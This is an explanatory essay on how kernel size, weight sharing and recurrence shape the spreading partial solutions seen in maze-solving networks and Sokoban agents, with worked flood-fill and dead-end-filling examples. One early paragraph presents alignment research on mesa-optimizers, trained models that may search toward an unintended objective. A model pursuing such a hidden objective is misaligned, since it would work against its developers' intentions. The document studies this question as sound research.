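# Does convolutional and recurrent architecture explain the spreading activity seen in maze and Sokoban networks?

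## What are these networks, and how fast can information move in them?

Convolutional networks are neural networks that work on grids, such as images or game boards. They update every square at once, computing each new value from the old values of that square and its near neighbours. Some repeat the same computation many times before giving an answer. Researchers have trained these repeating networks to solve mazes and to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They often find that a network's internal values partway through a puzzle contain a partial solution, which grows across the board from one square to the next.

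Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) published an early example in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* They trained a network to mark the shortest route through pictures of small mazes and plotted its output after every round of computation. In one maze, the output at the fourth round showed two routes leaving the start. The network's confidence then rose on the correct route and fell elsewhere until the output matched the solution exactly at the seventh round, though a few pixels flipped again at the ninth. The activity narrowed to the correct route more than it spread steadily along a corridor. In the same paper, a network that computes running totals along a string of bits showed a more orderly progression, settling the early bits first and the last ones at the end.

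A network that passes information only between neighbours has to pass it in short steps, whatever it is computing. Such pictures alone therefore don't show that training has discovered a search procedure. To explain the spreading, we need to separate what the architecture makes unavoidable, what it only makes more likely, and what training adds. The unavoidable part is the easiest to identify, because we can derive it on paper without training anything.

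Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They look for learned search because a network that searches could be searching for the wrong thing. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and co-authors coined the term *mesa-optimizer* for a trained model that itself runs an optimisation process towards some objective. Researchers disagree about whether the Sokoban networks are mesa-optimizers.

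### Terms

A *kernel* is a small grid of weights, which are numbers learned during training. To compute a square's new value, the network centres the kernel on that square, multiplies each weight by the value underneath it, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A 3×3 kernel therefore uses the square itself and its eight neighbours. In practice, each square holds several numbers, one per *channel*, and the kernel has a separate set of weights for each pair of input and output channels.

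*Spatial weight sharing* means that the network uses the same kernel at every position of the board. *Recurrence* means that it repeatedly applies the same block of weights to its own state, the values it currently holds. A network can have either one without the other. For example, an ordinary image classifier shares weights over space but is not recurrent, because each layer has different weights.

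An *inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Many different rules could solve the same fifty thousand training mazes but give different answers on the next one, and the architecture helps determine which rule the network learns.

*Local propagation* is computation in which each square is updated from its neighbours, so information travels in short steps. For example, one rule starts with the start square of a maze marked and repeatedly marks any floor square next to a marked one. The marked region grows along the corridors, and its moving edge is called the *front*. Another local rule turns any floor square with walls on three sides into a wall, unless it is the start or the goal. Repeating this rule fills the dead ends until only the route is left, at least in a maze without loops. This procedure, called dead-end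 filling, is one candidate for what trained maze networks do. Both rules fit inside a 3×3 kernel, and at a glance both look like activity spreading through a maze, but only the marking rule explores outward from the start.

*General search* is a much stronger notion. It means a procedure that generates candidate plans, evaluates their outcomes and picks one, and that works across many goals and problem structures. It is also stronger than what researchers usually test for in Sokoban. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning if it chooses actions by forming plans and evaluating them on their predicted consequences. An agent that can plan only in Sokoban could meet that standard.

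### Two puzzles and two networks

In the maze task, the network receives a picture with black walls, a red start and a green goal. It must return a picture of the same size that marks the squares of the shortest route. Training is supervised, meaning every training maze comes with its correct route, and the loss (the quantity that training reduces) averages the error over all the pixels. The training data don't include correct intermediate answers. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained on 9×9 mazes and tested on 13×13 mazes.

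*End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2022) built on that work with an improved maze solver called DT-Net, short for "Deep Thinking". One convolutional layer turns the picture of the maze into 128 channels of features. A block of convolutional layers then runs over those features repeatedly, and three more convolutional layers turn the result into an answer. One pass through the repeated block is an *iteration*. Bansal and colleagues changed the earlier design in two ways. They feed a fresh copy of the maze into the block at every iteration, so that errors building up in the state cannot erase the problem. They also train the block to improve half-finished answers taken from a random point in the run, which discourages behaviour tied to a particular iteration number. The network trained on 9×9 mazes with at most 30 iterations, and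 it solved about 97% of 59×59 mazes when it ran for longer. On a hundred 201×201 mazes, it got 74 exactly right and another 20 wrong by a single pixel.

In Sokoban, an agent moves up, down, left or right on a small grid with walls, four boxes and four target squares. If it steps into a box, the box moves one square in the same direction, provided the square beyond is free of walls and other boxes. The agent can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a careless early move can make the level unsolvable. The usual training levels have an 8×8 playing area. The agent earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step.

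Sokoban's rules are also local, since what happens on a square depends only on squares up to two away (the agent, the box in front of it and the square beyond the box). A network that updates each square from its neighbours therefore fits the puzzle before training begins.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, the network that researchers have studied most closely on Sokoban. It learns by reinforcement, from rewards alone, and it is *model-free*, meaning that its designers gave it neither a simulator of the game nor a planning routine. Its building block, the ConvLSTM, is a memory unit that keeps a grid of values for each channel and has learned gates that control what it writes and keeps. A DRC stacks several ConvLSTM layers, each with its own weights, and runs the whole stack several times for every move.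 Each run is called a *tick*, and DRC(3,3) has three layers and runs for three ticks per move. The state carries over between moves, so the network can use results it computed before earlier moves. After a billion steps of play, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unseen levels from the easiest of three difficulty sets.

Guez and colleagues presented the result as planning without built-in planning machinery, and they described convolution and recurrent memory as "weak but common inductive biases". They are weak in the sense that engineers use both for all kinds of problems, but they may not be weak for a grid puzzle with local rules.

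Bush and colleagues later examined the internals of a DRC(3,3). Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did the same in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, using a network from a separate training run. Both groups found future moves represented on the network's internal copy of the board, with routes that grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets.

### The speed limit

A kernel of width 2r + 1 covers r squares on either side of its centre, so r is 1 for a 3×3 kernel. Straight-line distance here means the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps between two squares, ignoring obstacles, because a square kernel also covers diagonal neighbours. An update is one application of one kernel layer to the whole board.

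After one update, a square's value depends only on inputs within distance r. After a second update it depends on values within distance r, each of which already depended on inputs within r of itself, so inputs up to 2r away can matter and none beyond. The general step is the same. If every value after T updates depends only on inputs within rT, then after one more update it depends only on inputs within

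r + rT = r(T + 1).

The *reach* of the network after T updates is rT, the greatest straight-line distance from which an input can affect a square. The inputs that can affect a given square fill a block 2rT + 1 squares wide. With 3×3 kernels, this block is 7×7 after three layers and 19×19 after nine.

The limit comes from the size of the kernels and the number of layers in series. It does not depend on training, weight sharing or recurrence, so it also holds for a network with random weights or a stack of layers with a different kernel in each. Feeding the input in again at every iteration, as DT-Net does, does not let information travel farther, because later copies have fewer layers left to pass through than the original.

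The running-totals task shows this limit. The last bit of the answer depends on every bit of the input, so information has to cross the whole string. Schwarzschild and colleagues report that networks with fewer than N layers cannot learn strings of N bits using ordinary kernels, but that theirs could using *dilated* kernels, whose weights are spaced further apart to cover a longer stretch with the same number of weights. Performance depends on more than reach, however. On the same task, their recurrent networks did far better than ordinary deep networks of equal reach on strings longer than those in training.

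A recurrent convolutional network with 3×3 kernels is in effect a cellular automaton whose cells hold lists of real numbers and whose rule is learned in training. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at the same moment, each applying the same fixed rule to its own neighbourhood. In the best-known example, John Conway's Game of Life, a cell lives or dies according to how many of its eight neighbours are alive. No influence can therefore travel faster than one cell per generation, a limit enthusiasts call the speed of light.

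The comparison with cellular automata makes spreading look unremarkable, since patterns spread in almost any automaton. But it doesn't show that a network that works by local updates is doing something simple. The Game of Life also uses a local rule, and on a large enough board it can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. A local rule limits how soon distant parts of a grid can affect one another, but not, in general, what the grid can eventually compute.

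For DRC(3,3) the count goes as follows. The gates inside a ConvLSTM act on each square separately, so only the convolutions move information. Within a tick, each of the three layers takes the fresh output of the layer below. The bottom layer has nothing below it, and Guez and colleagues gave it the top layer's output from the previous tick instead. This feedback link strings the three ticks together into a single chain of nine 3×3 layers. Without it, the longest chain of layers within a move would have only five. (When Guez and colleagues removed the link, final performance dropped slightly and varied more between runs.)

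With nine layers in series, information can travel up to nine squares per move. The layers that first process the image add a little more, about three squares in the network of Taufeeque and colleagues. No two squares on an 8×8 board are more than seven apart, so information from any square of a Sokoban level can reach every other square before the agent's first move, with at least two layers left to use it.

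### Walls do not slow the signal

The speed limit applies to straight-line distance, even where the line passes through walls. A wall is just another input value that a kernel multiplies by a weight, so convolution itself does not stop a signal at a wall or steer it down a corridor. If activity in a trained network stays in the corridors, that restriction comes from the weights learned in training.

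The path between two squares can be much longer than the straight-line distance. For example, an 8×8 board could have four horizontal corridors, each eight squares long, separated by rows of wall with a single gap at alternating ends. The path from the top left to the far end of the last corridor is 34 steps, but that square is only six squares straight below the start. In a network with 3×3 kernels, information about the start can reach it after six layers. Activity that spreads only along the corridors, at one square per layer, needs 34 layers, or almost four moves in DRC(3,3).

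In this example, the architecture therefore requires at least six layers, but not as many as 34. Once a square's reach covers the whole board, a network with enough channels could in principle work out that square's place in the solution from the information already available there. Whether training would produce such a network depends on inductive bias.

Measurements suggest that trained networks run well below the limit. Bansal and colleagues report that their best version of DT-Net took 22 iterations on average to solve a 13×13 maze. The maze pictures in the earlier work of Schwarzschild and colleagues were 32 pixels wide, and each iteration of DT-Net has five convolutional layers. If all of these layers use 3×3 kernels, any pixel can affect any other within six iterations, so the network took more than three times as many as it needed for that. For the 201×201 mazes, whose pictures are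 408 pixels across, about 81 iterations would be enough, and Bansal and colleagues ran 2,000. The 13×13 result is the better guide because the 2,000 iterations were a budget, not a measured minimum.

The results in Sokoban are similar. On one 20×20 level, Taufeeque and colleagues saw the plan extend 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target during the first four moves, when the speed limit would have allowed at least 36. Bush and colleagues made their agent stand still for five moves at the start of a level and read off its plan after each of the 15 ticks with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to recognise a concept (here, a planned move) in a network's internal values. The plans kept getting more accurate with more ticks, although information can cross the board within the first three. Guez and colleagues had already found that extra time also improves play, with DRC networks solving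 about 5% more levels of medium difficulty when given up to ten idle moves at the start.

These figures count against the idea that solutions take many steps simply because distant squares cannot affect each other sooner. They do not prove that the networks follow corridors, because slow convergence for some other reason would give similar numbers.

### Ways around the limit

The speed limit applies throughout DT-Net because every part of the network, including the part that produces the answer, is convolutional. DRC has two components that let information move faster than this limit.

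Guez and colleagues added a step called *pool-and-inject* so that information could spread faster than the kernels allow. After each tick, the network computes the average and the maximum of each of a layer's 32 channels over the whole board, which gives 64 numbers. A learned linear map turns these into 32 numbers, and the network copies those 32 to every square as an extra input for the next tick. A change in one corner of the board can therefore affect the opposite corner one tick later, however large the board is.

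The broadcast carries only a summary, though. All squares receive the same 32 numbers, and neither an average nor a maximum records where on the board a value came from. The broadcast can indicate that some box still lacks a target, for example, but it is poorly suited to conveying the shape of a route. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the trained network uses it for a simpler message, the direction of the agent's next step. A strong signal for that direction at the agent's own square passes through the maximum and reaches all squares at once.

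The step also seems unnecessary. When Guez and colleagues removed it, the network learned markedly more slowly at first but then reached the same performance. This is roughly what one would expect on such a small board, where the convolutions alone connect all the squares within a move.

Bush and colleagues describe a version that departs further from a uniform local rule. In their equations, the linear map has separate weights for every square, so the same summary can affect each square differently. On an 8×8 board with 32 channels, this requires about 131,000 weights per layer, compared with about 2,000 if all squares shared the same map. Because the network does not fully share its weights over space, results from it are slightly weaker evidence about what a shared local rule can do.

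The other way around the limit is a *dense* layer at the output, in which every input has its own weight to every unit. To choose a move, DRC joins the final values of all squares into one long list and passes them through this layer, which combines information from the entire board in a single step. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, a 10×10 grid (the playing area plus a ring of wall) with 32 channels gives 3,200 values, and connecting them to 256 units takes about 800,000 weights. The layer comes last, and its results affect the state only indirectly, when the agent moves and the board changes. It can therefore help to pick an action from a plan, but it doesn't speed up the construction of the plan.

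The dense layer may not do much even there. Taufeeque and colleagues report that a probe with only 135 parameters can replace it and predict the next action with 77.9% accuracy. The probe also made it possible to test the rest of the network on larger boards than those in training, because a dense layer fits only one board size, while convolutional layers run on any size.

### The edges of the board

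Spatial weight sharing means that the network applies the same weights at every position, so if a pattern moves three squares to the right, the response to it also moves three squares, except near the edges of the board. A 3×3 kernel centred on a border square extends past the board, and the network usually fills the missing positions with zeros, known as *padding*. Because some of the weights now multiply these added zeros, the result can differ from what the same pattern would produce in the middle of the board.

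In DRC, Guez and colleagues mark the edge explicitly by adding a map to the input of the convolutions, with ones along the boundary and zeros inside. The edge is less distinct in the maze networks of Schwarzschild and colleagues. Their layers have no constant terms, so if black pixels count as zero, the padding outside the picture has the same effect on the first layer as solid wall.

Edge effects, like other information, travel inward one square per layer. Bush and colleagues used 8×8 boards without the surrounding ring of wall, so no square is more than four steps from the padding. Any square's value can therefore depend on its position on the board after four layers, which is less than half of the computation behind a single move.

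## Why might a repeated local update be the cheapest solution for training to find?

A convolutional network could in principle solve a small maze in a handful of updates, yet trained networks take many more, and their partial answers grow from square to square. One explanation is that repeating a local update is simply the cheapest way for such a network to solve the puzzle. The argument has four premises:

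1. A local rule can solve the task.
2. One small kernel can express that rule at every square.
3. Other solutions cost more.
4. Training favours cheaper solutions.

If all four hold, we should expect spreading activity from any successful training run, and we learn little from seeing it beyond the fact that the run succeeded. For mazes, we can easily check that a local rule exists and fits inside a kernel. It is harder to define the "cost" of a solution, and harder still to show that training favours solutions where it is low.

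### Flood fill as a kernel

*Flood fill* is the usual name for the rule that marks any open square next to a marked one. Let m(s) be 1 if square s is marked and 0 if it is not. One update computes

new m(s) = open(s) AND [m(s) OR m(up) OR m(down) OR m(left) OR m(right)],

where the last four terms refer to the squares on the four sides of s. A convolution can only add up weighted values, so the "or" has to become a sum. Over the channel of marks, we use the kernel

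```
0  1  0
1  1  1
0  1  0
```

and over a second channel, which holds 1 for each wall, we use a kernel with −6 at the centre and zeros elsewhere. Adding the two results gives

x = m(s) + m(up) + m(down) + m(left) + m(right) − 6 · wall(s),

and the square's new mark is 1 if x is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. An open square with a marked neighbour scores at least 1. An open square with no marks on or beside it scores 0, and a wall can never score more than 5 − 6 = −1.

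Here is a short corridor with two bends, where # is a wall and the numbers label the open squares in order from the start:

```
0  1  2  #
#  #  3  #
#  #  4  5
```

At first only square 0 has a mark. In the first update, square 1 scores 1 and gains a mark, while square 2 scores 0 and stays blank. The wall below square 0 also touches a marked square, but it scores 1 − 6 = −5 and stays blank. Each later update marks one more square, so the front reaches square 5 after five updates.

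Square 5 is three columns across and two rows down from square 0. If we also put ones in the corners of the kernel, the front reaches square 5 after only three updates, because it jumps diagonally from 1 to 3 and from 3 to 5. But players can't move diagonally, so weights that match the rules of movement give the slower front.

Earle, Togelius and colleagues (2023) set weights of this kind by hand in *Pathfinding Neural Cellular Automata*, with the same cross of ones and the same −6. (The threshold printed in their appendix gives 1 for a score of 0, which would mark every open square at once, but their explanation implies the threshold used here.) Their network floods from the start and the goal together, and a third channel counts how many updates ago a flood reached each square. This takes 17 nonzero weights in total.

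Flood fill eventually marks every square connected to the start, so it doesn't produce a route by itself. Earle and colleagues added a second stage. Where the two floods meet, a path signal appears and passes to any neighbour that was flooded exactly one update earlier. This rule is also local, and it traces the shortest route back to both ends.

Dead-end filling needs only small changes to the flood-fill kernel. We start with every open square marked, set the centre weight to 0, raise the threshold from 1 to 2, and add a bonus of 2 for the start and the goal. Any other square now keeps its mark only while at least two neighbours are marked. If the goal were square 3, square 5 would lose its mark in the first update and square 4 in the second, leaving the route from 0 to 3 marked.

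Training can find such a rule very quickly if much of it is built into the architecture. Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026), in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models*, trained a model with 18 weights on 30×30 mazes that each have a single route. It learned dead-end filling from solved mazes alone, in 0.13 seconds on one GPU, and solved every test maze. However, they built in the 3×3 window and the weight sharing, so the result shows how little was left to learn. It can't show that training prefers local rules to others.

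The first two premises are weaker for other tasks. Hoover and colleagues point out that in mazes with several routes, the answer depends on quantities the picture does not contain, such as each square's distance to the goal, so a local rule needs extra channels to compute them. Some maze procedures also don't fit a small kernel. Earle and colleagues also hand-coded depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end and then returns to the last branch it skipped. Their version needs 5×5 kernels and an operation that compares all squares at once, because the skipped branch could be anywhere. In Sokoban the moves are local, but nobody knows a short local rule that solves every level, so the premises are more plausible for parts of the job, such as extending a route by one square, than for the whole puzzle.

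### Cheaper in what sense?

"Cheapest" could mean needing the fewest weights, training examples or updates, or being the easiest for gradient descent to find. (Gradient descent is the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights in the direction that reduces the loss.) A solution that ranks best on one of these measures can rank worse on another.

The advantage of a repeated local update is clearest in the number of weights. On a 10×10 board with 32 channels, a shared 3×3 kernel has 9 × 32 × 32 = 9,216 weights. A dense map from the whole state to a new state of the same size has (100 × 32)² = 10,240,000, about 1,100 times as many. Most of the reduction comes from weight sharing. If every square had its own 3×3 kernel, the layer would have 921,600 weights, so sharing reduces the count by a factor of 100 and locality by a factor of about 11.

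A dense network could reproduce a shared kernel by setting most of its weights to zero and repeating the kernel's values at each position, so having fewer weights does not by itself explain why a network learns better. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) therefore examines what training does with limited data. In its simplest example, each picture has a single nonzero pixel, either +1 or −1, and the network must report its sign. Standard training of a dense network would give the same predictions if we treated each picture as a point in space and rotated them all in the same way. This means the prediction for a new picture can depend only on its overlap with the training pictures. If the new picture's nonzero pixel was always zero in training, every overlap is zero and the network does no better than chance. The dense network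 needs examples covering most of the pixels, whereas a shared kernel can transfer what it learns at one pixel to all the others.

In Li and colleagues' main result, a network must decide whether the first or second half of a list of d random numbers has the larger sum of squares. The number of examples a dense network needs grows as d², while a convolutional network needs a constant number. The proof covers plain gradient descent from random Gaussian weights, but not Adam, a popular variant that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. For Adam, they prove a smaller gap on a different task.

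*Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (Lahoti, Karp and colleagues, 2024) separates the effects of these two properties. Each input in its task has k patches of d numbers each. One patch, chosen at random, contains a faint signal, the others contain noise, and the network must output the signal's sign. The table lists the paper's bounds on the number of examples beside the weight counts from above. The bounds leave out constants, logarithms and the noise level.

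| Type of layer | Weights (10×10 board, 32 channels) | Training examples (patch task) |
|---|---|---|
| One shared 3×3 kernel | 9,216 | at most of order k + d |
| A separate 3×3 kernel for each square | 921,600 | at least of order kd |
| Dense | 10,240,000 | at least of order k²d |

With a hundred patches of nine numbers each, the three expressions equal 109, 900 and 90,000. The proofs assume one-hidden-layer networks, Gaussian noise, and a training method that, like gradient descent, has no preferred directions.

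Weight sharing helps in the patch task because the signal can appear in any patch. In *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (2020), Malach and Shalev-Shwartz studied a task in which the answer depends on one short run of neighbouring inputs, and reported that locality was enough and sharing added nothing. Mazes are more like the patch task, since the same dead end can occur anywhere. But these theorems concern networks that give a single yes-or-no answer, and none covers a layer that runs repeatedly on its own output.

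Maze experiments also support this. Earle and colleagues trained several types of network to draw the shortest route through 16×16 mazes. A repeated convolution with 86,400 weights got 96% of unseen mazes exactly right, while a dense network with 16 million weights got less than 3%.

Propagation, however, often takes many updates. In *Do Neural Networks for Segmentation Understand Insideness?*, Villalobos, Štih and colleagues (2021) studied a task in which a picture contains one closed curve and the network must label each pixel that isn't on the curve as inside or outside. One solution spreads the label "outside" from the picture's border and stops at the curve. A single 3×3 kernel can do this, but a winding curve can require many updates, with an upper bound of 42² = 1,764 for a 42×42 picture. Another solution draws a line from each pixel to the border and counts how many times it crosses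 the curve, since an odd count means that the pixel is inside. With dilated kernels this takes about eight layers, but two of them need 63 kernels each, and that number grows with the size of the picture. Spreading the label therefore needs fewer weights but can need many more updates.

### Two solutions in the same network

The main objection to the argument is that these comparisons are between architectures, while every solution within a single network has the same number of weights. The shared kernel has 9,216 weights whether training arrives at flood fill, dead-end filling, or a rule that recognises common maze shapes and fails on unusual ones. The weight count therefore cannot explain why training would produce propagation rather than another solution, and the argument needs to identify some other resource that propagation uses less of.

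One possible reason is that a recurrent network must use the same weights at every update. Suppose another solution spends six updates copying the layout of the maze to every square, then computes at each square whether it lies on the route. The network would have to behave differently in the two phases, so its state would need to track time. Flood fill does the same thing at every update, and once the front can spread no further, more updates change nothing.

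Keeping time would be fairly easy, since the hand-coded network of Earle and colleagues counts updates with a handful of weights. Storage would be harder, because every square would need to hold a description of the whole board, which is hard to fit into 32 channels even for an 8×8 level and much harder for a 201×201 maze.

Earle and colleagues also tested how much reusing weights matters. A network with 64 separate convolutional layers and 5.5 million weights got 97% of unseen 16×16 mazes exactly right, as did one that reused a single layer of 22,464 weights. On 32×32 mazes, the network with the reused layer scored 89 and the one with separate layers scored 82, on a scale where 100 is perfect and a blank answer gets 0. The comparison is rough, because the two networks had different numbers of channels and some other settings had runs that failed completely. But it suggests that reusing weights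 over time matters more for transfer to larger mazes than for solving mazes of the training size.

A second possible explanation is that some training, such as DT-Net's, rewards a good answer at any stopping point. The copy-then-solve method produces none of the answer until its last few updates, so it scores badly whenever training stops it early. An answer that grows gradually gets partial credit, since the loss averages over pixels. DRC faces a similar pressure because it has to choose a move after every three ticks and loses a little reward for each step. But this pressure also favors speed, since a network that solved the whole maze in six iterations would score even better. The explanation therefore accounts better for answers growing gradually than for their taking so long.

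### Simple steps and sparse weights

Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, proposed a measure of cost that can differ between two solutions in the same network. They treat a network as a set of n modules and an algorithm as a set of steps f₁, …, fₙ, one for each module. If C(f) is the number of examples that a module needs to learn step f, the network *aligns* with the algorithm at level M when

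n · max C(fᵢ) ≤ M.

A small M means that every step is easy to learn. They call this *algorithmic alignment*.

Their main example is the Bellman–Ford algorithm for shortest paths, which repeatedly updates the best known distance from the start to each point u:

new distance(u) = min over v of [distance(v) + cost(v, u)].

Flood fill is a simplified version of Bellman–Ford that records only whether a point has been reached. Xu and colleagues compared dense networks with *graph networks*, which update each node of a graph from the nodes connected to it. A maze is a graph whose nodes are the open squares. To imitate Bellman–Ford, a graph network needs to learn only the update above, while a dense network has to learn the whole loop.

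They prove that a network aligned at level M can learn the task from M examples, up to constant factors in the error. But the proof assumes that the modules train one after another, that each receives the correct output for its own step, and that small changes in a module's training data or input cause only small changes in its output. The maze networks and DRC never see correct intermediate steps. Providing them would also determine in advance which algorithm the network learns, which is what the argument is supposed to explain. *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers* (2022), by Dudzik and Veličković, notes a further proof for the *neural tangent kernel* regime, an idealised setting in which very wide networks barely change their weights during training.

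Xu and colleagues trained their networks end to end, without intermediate answers, on a shortest-path game that takes Bellman–Ford seven rounds to solve. Graph networks with seven rounds reached 95% accuracy, but those with four reached 94%, which Xu and colleagues attribute to a faster version of the algorithm. Their graph networks connected every pair of points, so information could pass between any two points in one round. A network's alignment with Bellman–Ford may explain why it learns shortest paths from few examples, but it doesn't imply that the network will carry out the algorithm's steps one at a time.

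*Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result for graph networks trained with a penalty on every nonzero weight. This penalty can separate two solutions in the same architecture, because one may leave more weights at zero. The paper shows that no network with fewer nonzero weights than K steps of Bellman–Ford require can fit a small set of specially chosen training graphs, and that any network that fits them with exactly that number must behave like Bellman–Ford. A network whose penalised loss is close enough to the minimum therefore computes K steps of the algorithm on graphs of any size, with an error proportional to how far the loss is above that minimum.

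In their experiment, a two-layer network trained with a similar but smoother penalty had an average relative error of 0.006 on new graphs, compared with 0.288 without the penalty. They also ran the trained networks three times in a row to get six steps instead of two. On graphs with 1,000 nodes, the penalised network's error stayed near 0.004, while the other network's rose from 0.018 to 0.095.

This is the best theoretical support for the idea that training favours a repeated local update, but it relies on strong assumptions. Nerem and colleagues built the minimum over neighbours into the architecture, so training didn't have to discover Bellman–Ford's central operation. They also chose the training graphs to rule out the alternatives. They prove what follows if the loss is close to its minimum, but they don't prove that gradient descent gets it that low. A follow-up, *Which Algorithms Can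 Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026), reduces the training set to K + 1 graphs and replaces the penalty with one that gradient descent can handle directly, but it requires exactly K layers.

Training can succeed without finding the textbook algorithm. *MINAR* (2026), which presents a method for finding the working parts of trained graph networks, recovered the Bellman–Ford computation in one network but also showed that a model had learned a shortcut for breadth-first search based on shortest-path distances. The maze networks that Earle and colleagues trained did not learn the hand-coded flood fill either. In one example, activation first covered all the open squares, then strengthened between the start and the goal while it faded elsewhere. This is still local propagation, so the result fits better with training favouring local rules in general than with training favouring the simplest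 local rule.

### When training misses the local rule

The insideness study is the clearest counterexample to the last premise. Villalobos and colleagues proved that a ConvLSTM with one 3×3 kernel can flood the outside correctly for any curve. To help the network, they marked the picture's border as outside in its initial state. They then trained networks on 42×42 pictures, with 95,000 examples from each family of curves, and tried thousands of settings.

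A one-layer ConvLSTM did poorly even on the curves it trained on. A two-layer version labelled new curves from the same family almost perfectly but failed on other families. Its intermediate outputs showed activity spreading inward from the border, but activity also spread from the curve itself in both directions, because the network had not learned to stop the spread there. Anyone who saw only the spreading could have mistaken it for a working fill.

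The same architecture learned the right rule when trained differently. Villalobos and colleagues trained it on a new family of curves, drawn by random walks, and varied the picture size and the number of updates. After training on 18×18 pictures with few updates, the two-layer network correctly labelled at least 80% of the 42×42 pictures in each of the original families, and its intermediate outputs now matched the flood. After training on 42×42 random-walk pictures, it got less than 40% right in two of the three families. Their explanation is that gradient descent has to trace each error back through every update, which becomes unreliable over long chains. Supplying the correct state after each update also worked, as one would expect from the theorem of Xu and colleagues.

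*Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) compared networks of about 32,000 weights on the same kind of single-route maze that Hoover and colleagues used. A repeated transformer, in which any square can draw on any other, solved 18.6% of the mazes. It solved 99.4% when its connections followed the maze's graph, which supports the idea that local structure makes the solution easier to find. But a recurrent graph network with the same connections solved only 5.8% when training traced errors back through the whole run.

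Salvatori and colleagues got a similar graph network to 99.9% by scoring its answer repeatedly during the run and tracing errors back through only the last part of the computation before each score. They also added a separate memory for the current answer and some noise at test time, so the gain does not come from the scoring alone. But the failed network also had local connections and shared weights, and the rule needed few weights in both cases, yet only one training method found it.

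## What do maze networks learn within these limits?

A 3×3 kernel can implement flood fill, dead-end filling and many messier rules, so we can't tell from the architecture alone which of them a trained maze network uses. Most of the evidence comes from networks published in 2021 and 2022, which researchers have since run for thousands of iterations, interfered with halfway through a maze and tested on unusual mazes.

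### More layers than reach requires

*The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) reports an early experiment that bears directly on the speed limit. It compared networks that repeat one block of convolutional layers with networks whose blocks all have separate weights. Each network had between 8 and 44 layers and was trained and tested on mazes of a single size (9×9, 11×11 or 13×13). At equal depth, the two kinds solved almost the same share of mazes. Networks therefore do not need recurrence to solve mazes of the size they were trained on, which agrees with the later results of Earle and colleagues.

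Depth made much more difference. According to the paper, information can cross the smallest mazes in eight 3×3 layers and the largest in twelve, but accuracy kept rising beyond twenty layers. The team then switched to dilated kernels to extend the networks' reach and trained on 9×9 mazes again. The table shows the percentage of mazes solved.

| Layers | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One repeated block | 75.1 | 90.4 | 94.7 | 95.2 |
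| Separate blocks | 75.6 | 90.6 | 93.8 | 95.0 |

Even the eight-layer networks could carry information farther than the mazes required, yet they failed on a quarter of them. The extra layers in deeper networks must therefore have helped for some reason other than carrying information farther. A local rule that needs many steps would explain this, but so would any other long calculation.

### Running the network for longer

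A network with separate weights in each layer has a fixed depth, while a recurrent network can run for any number of iterations. Schwarzschild and colleagues used extra iterations to solve 13×13 mazes with networks trained on 9×9 ones. But when such networks ran for far longer, their answers became much less accurate, a problem Bansal and colleagues named *overthinking*.

DT-Net has two remedies for it. One is the fresh copy of the maze at every iteration, which Bansal and colleagues call *recall*. The other is training on half-finished answers, which they call *progressive* training. They run the network for a random number of iterations n, treat the resulting state as a new starting point, run it for another random number k, and score the answer. The weights are adjusted only for what happened in the last k iterations. The total loss is

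(1 − α) · (error after a full run of 30 iterations) + α · (error after the n + k iterations),

and the best maze networks used α = 0.01.

Bansal and colleagues trained networks with and without each remedy and tested them on 59×59 mazes. Networks without recall failed, even with progressive training. Networks with recall alone solved 83% of the mazes on average, and those with both remedies solved 97%. Ordinary networks as deep as a 30-iteration run failed completely.

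All the recurrent versions had small shared kernels and a repeated block, but these alone did not produce a method that works on large mazes. Recall is also part of the architecture, but it is unrelated to locality, and a network without it could in principle store the walls in some of its 128 channels. Progressive training, which doesn't change the architecture, closed most of the remaining gap even though its weight in the loss was only one hundredth.

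Progressive training matters less on some tasks. In the running-totals task, networks with recall were trained on 32 bits and tested on 512. They reached about 97% accuracy with or without progressive training, but took roughly twice as many iterations without it.

Bansal and colleagues also interfered with trained networks after 50 iterations, when they had already solved the maze. When they replaced the whole state with zeros, the network solved the maze again. When they moved the goal two steps closer to the start, the network corrected its answer within very few iterations. They also swapped in the state from a different maze. Networks with recall returned to the solution of the maze in their input, whereas a network without recall would have carried on with the other maze. The rule these networks learned can therefore rebuild a lost or wrong state from the input image.

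### Dead-end filling, step by step

Dead-end filling accounts for much but not all of this behaviour. Here is a small maze without loops, where S is the start, G is the goal and # is a wall. In each update, any open square other than S or G closes if it has only one open neighbour. The numbers show the update in which each square closes, and squares marked o stay open.

```
S  o  o  o  G
#  #  5  #  #
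1  2  4  3  2
#  #  #  #  1
```

The two tips of the side branch close first, which turns their neighbours into new dead ends. The square marked 4, where the branch forks, can't close in the third update because the squares above it and to its right are still open. It closes once the longer arm has filled, and the square marked 5 follows. The junction above has open neighbours on both sides, so the filling stops there and only the route remains. This works in any maze without loops, because every side branch has tips where the filling can begin.

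Flood fill gives a *breadth-first* front, which reaches squares in order of their distance from the start. If each square records the update in which the front arrives, the same maze looks like this:

```
0  1  2  3  4
#  #  3  #  #
6  5  4  5  6
#  #  #  #  7
```

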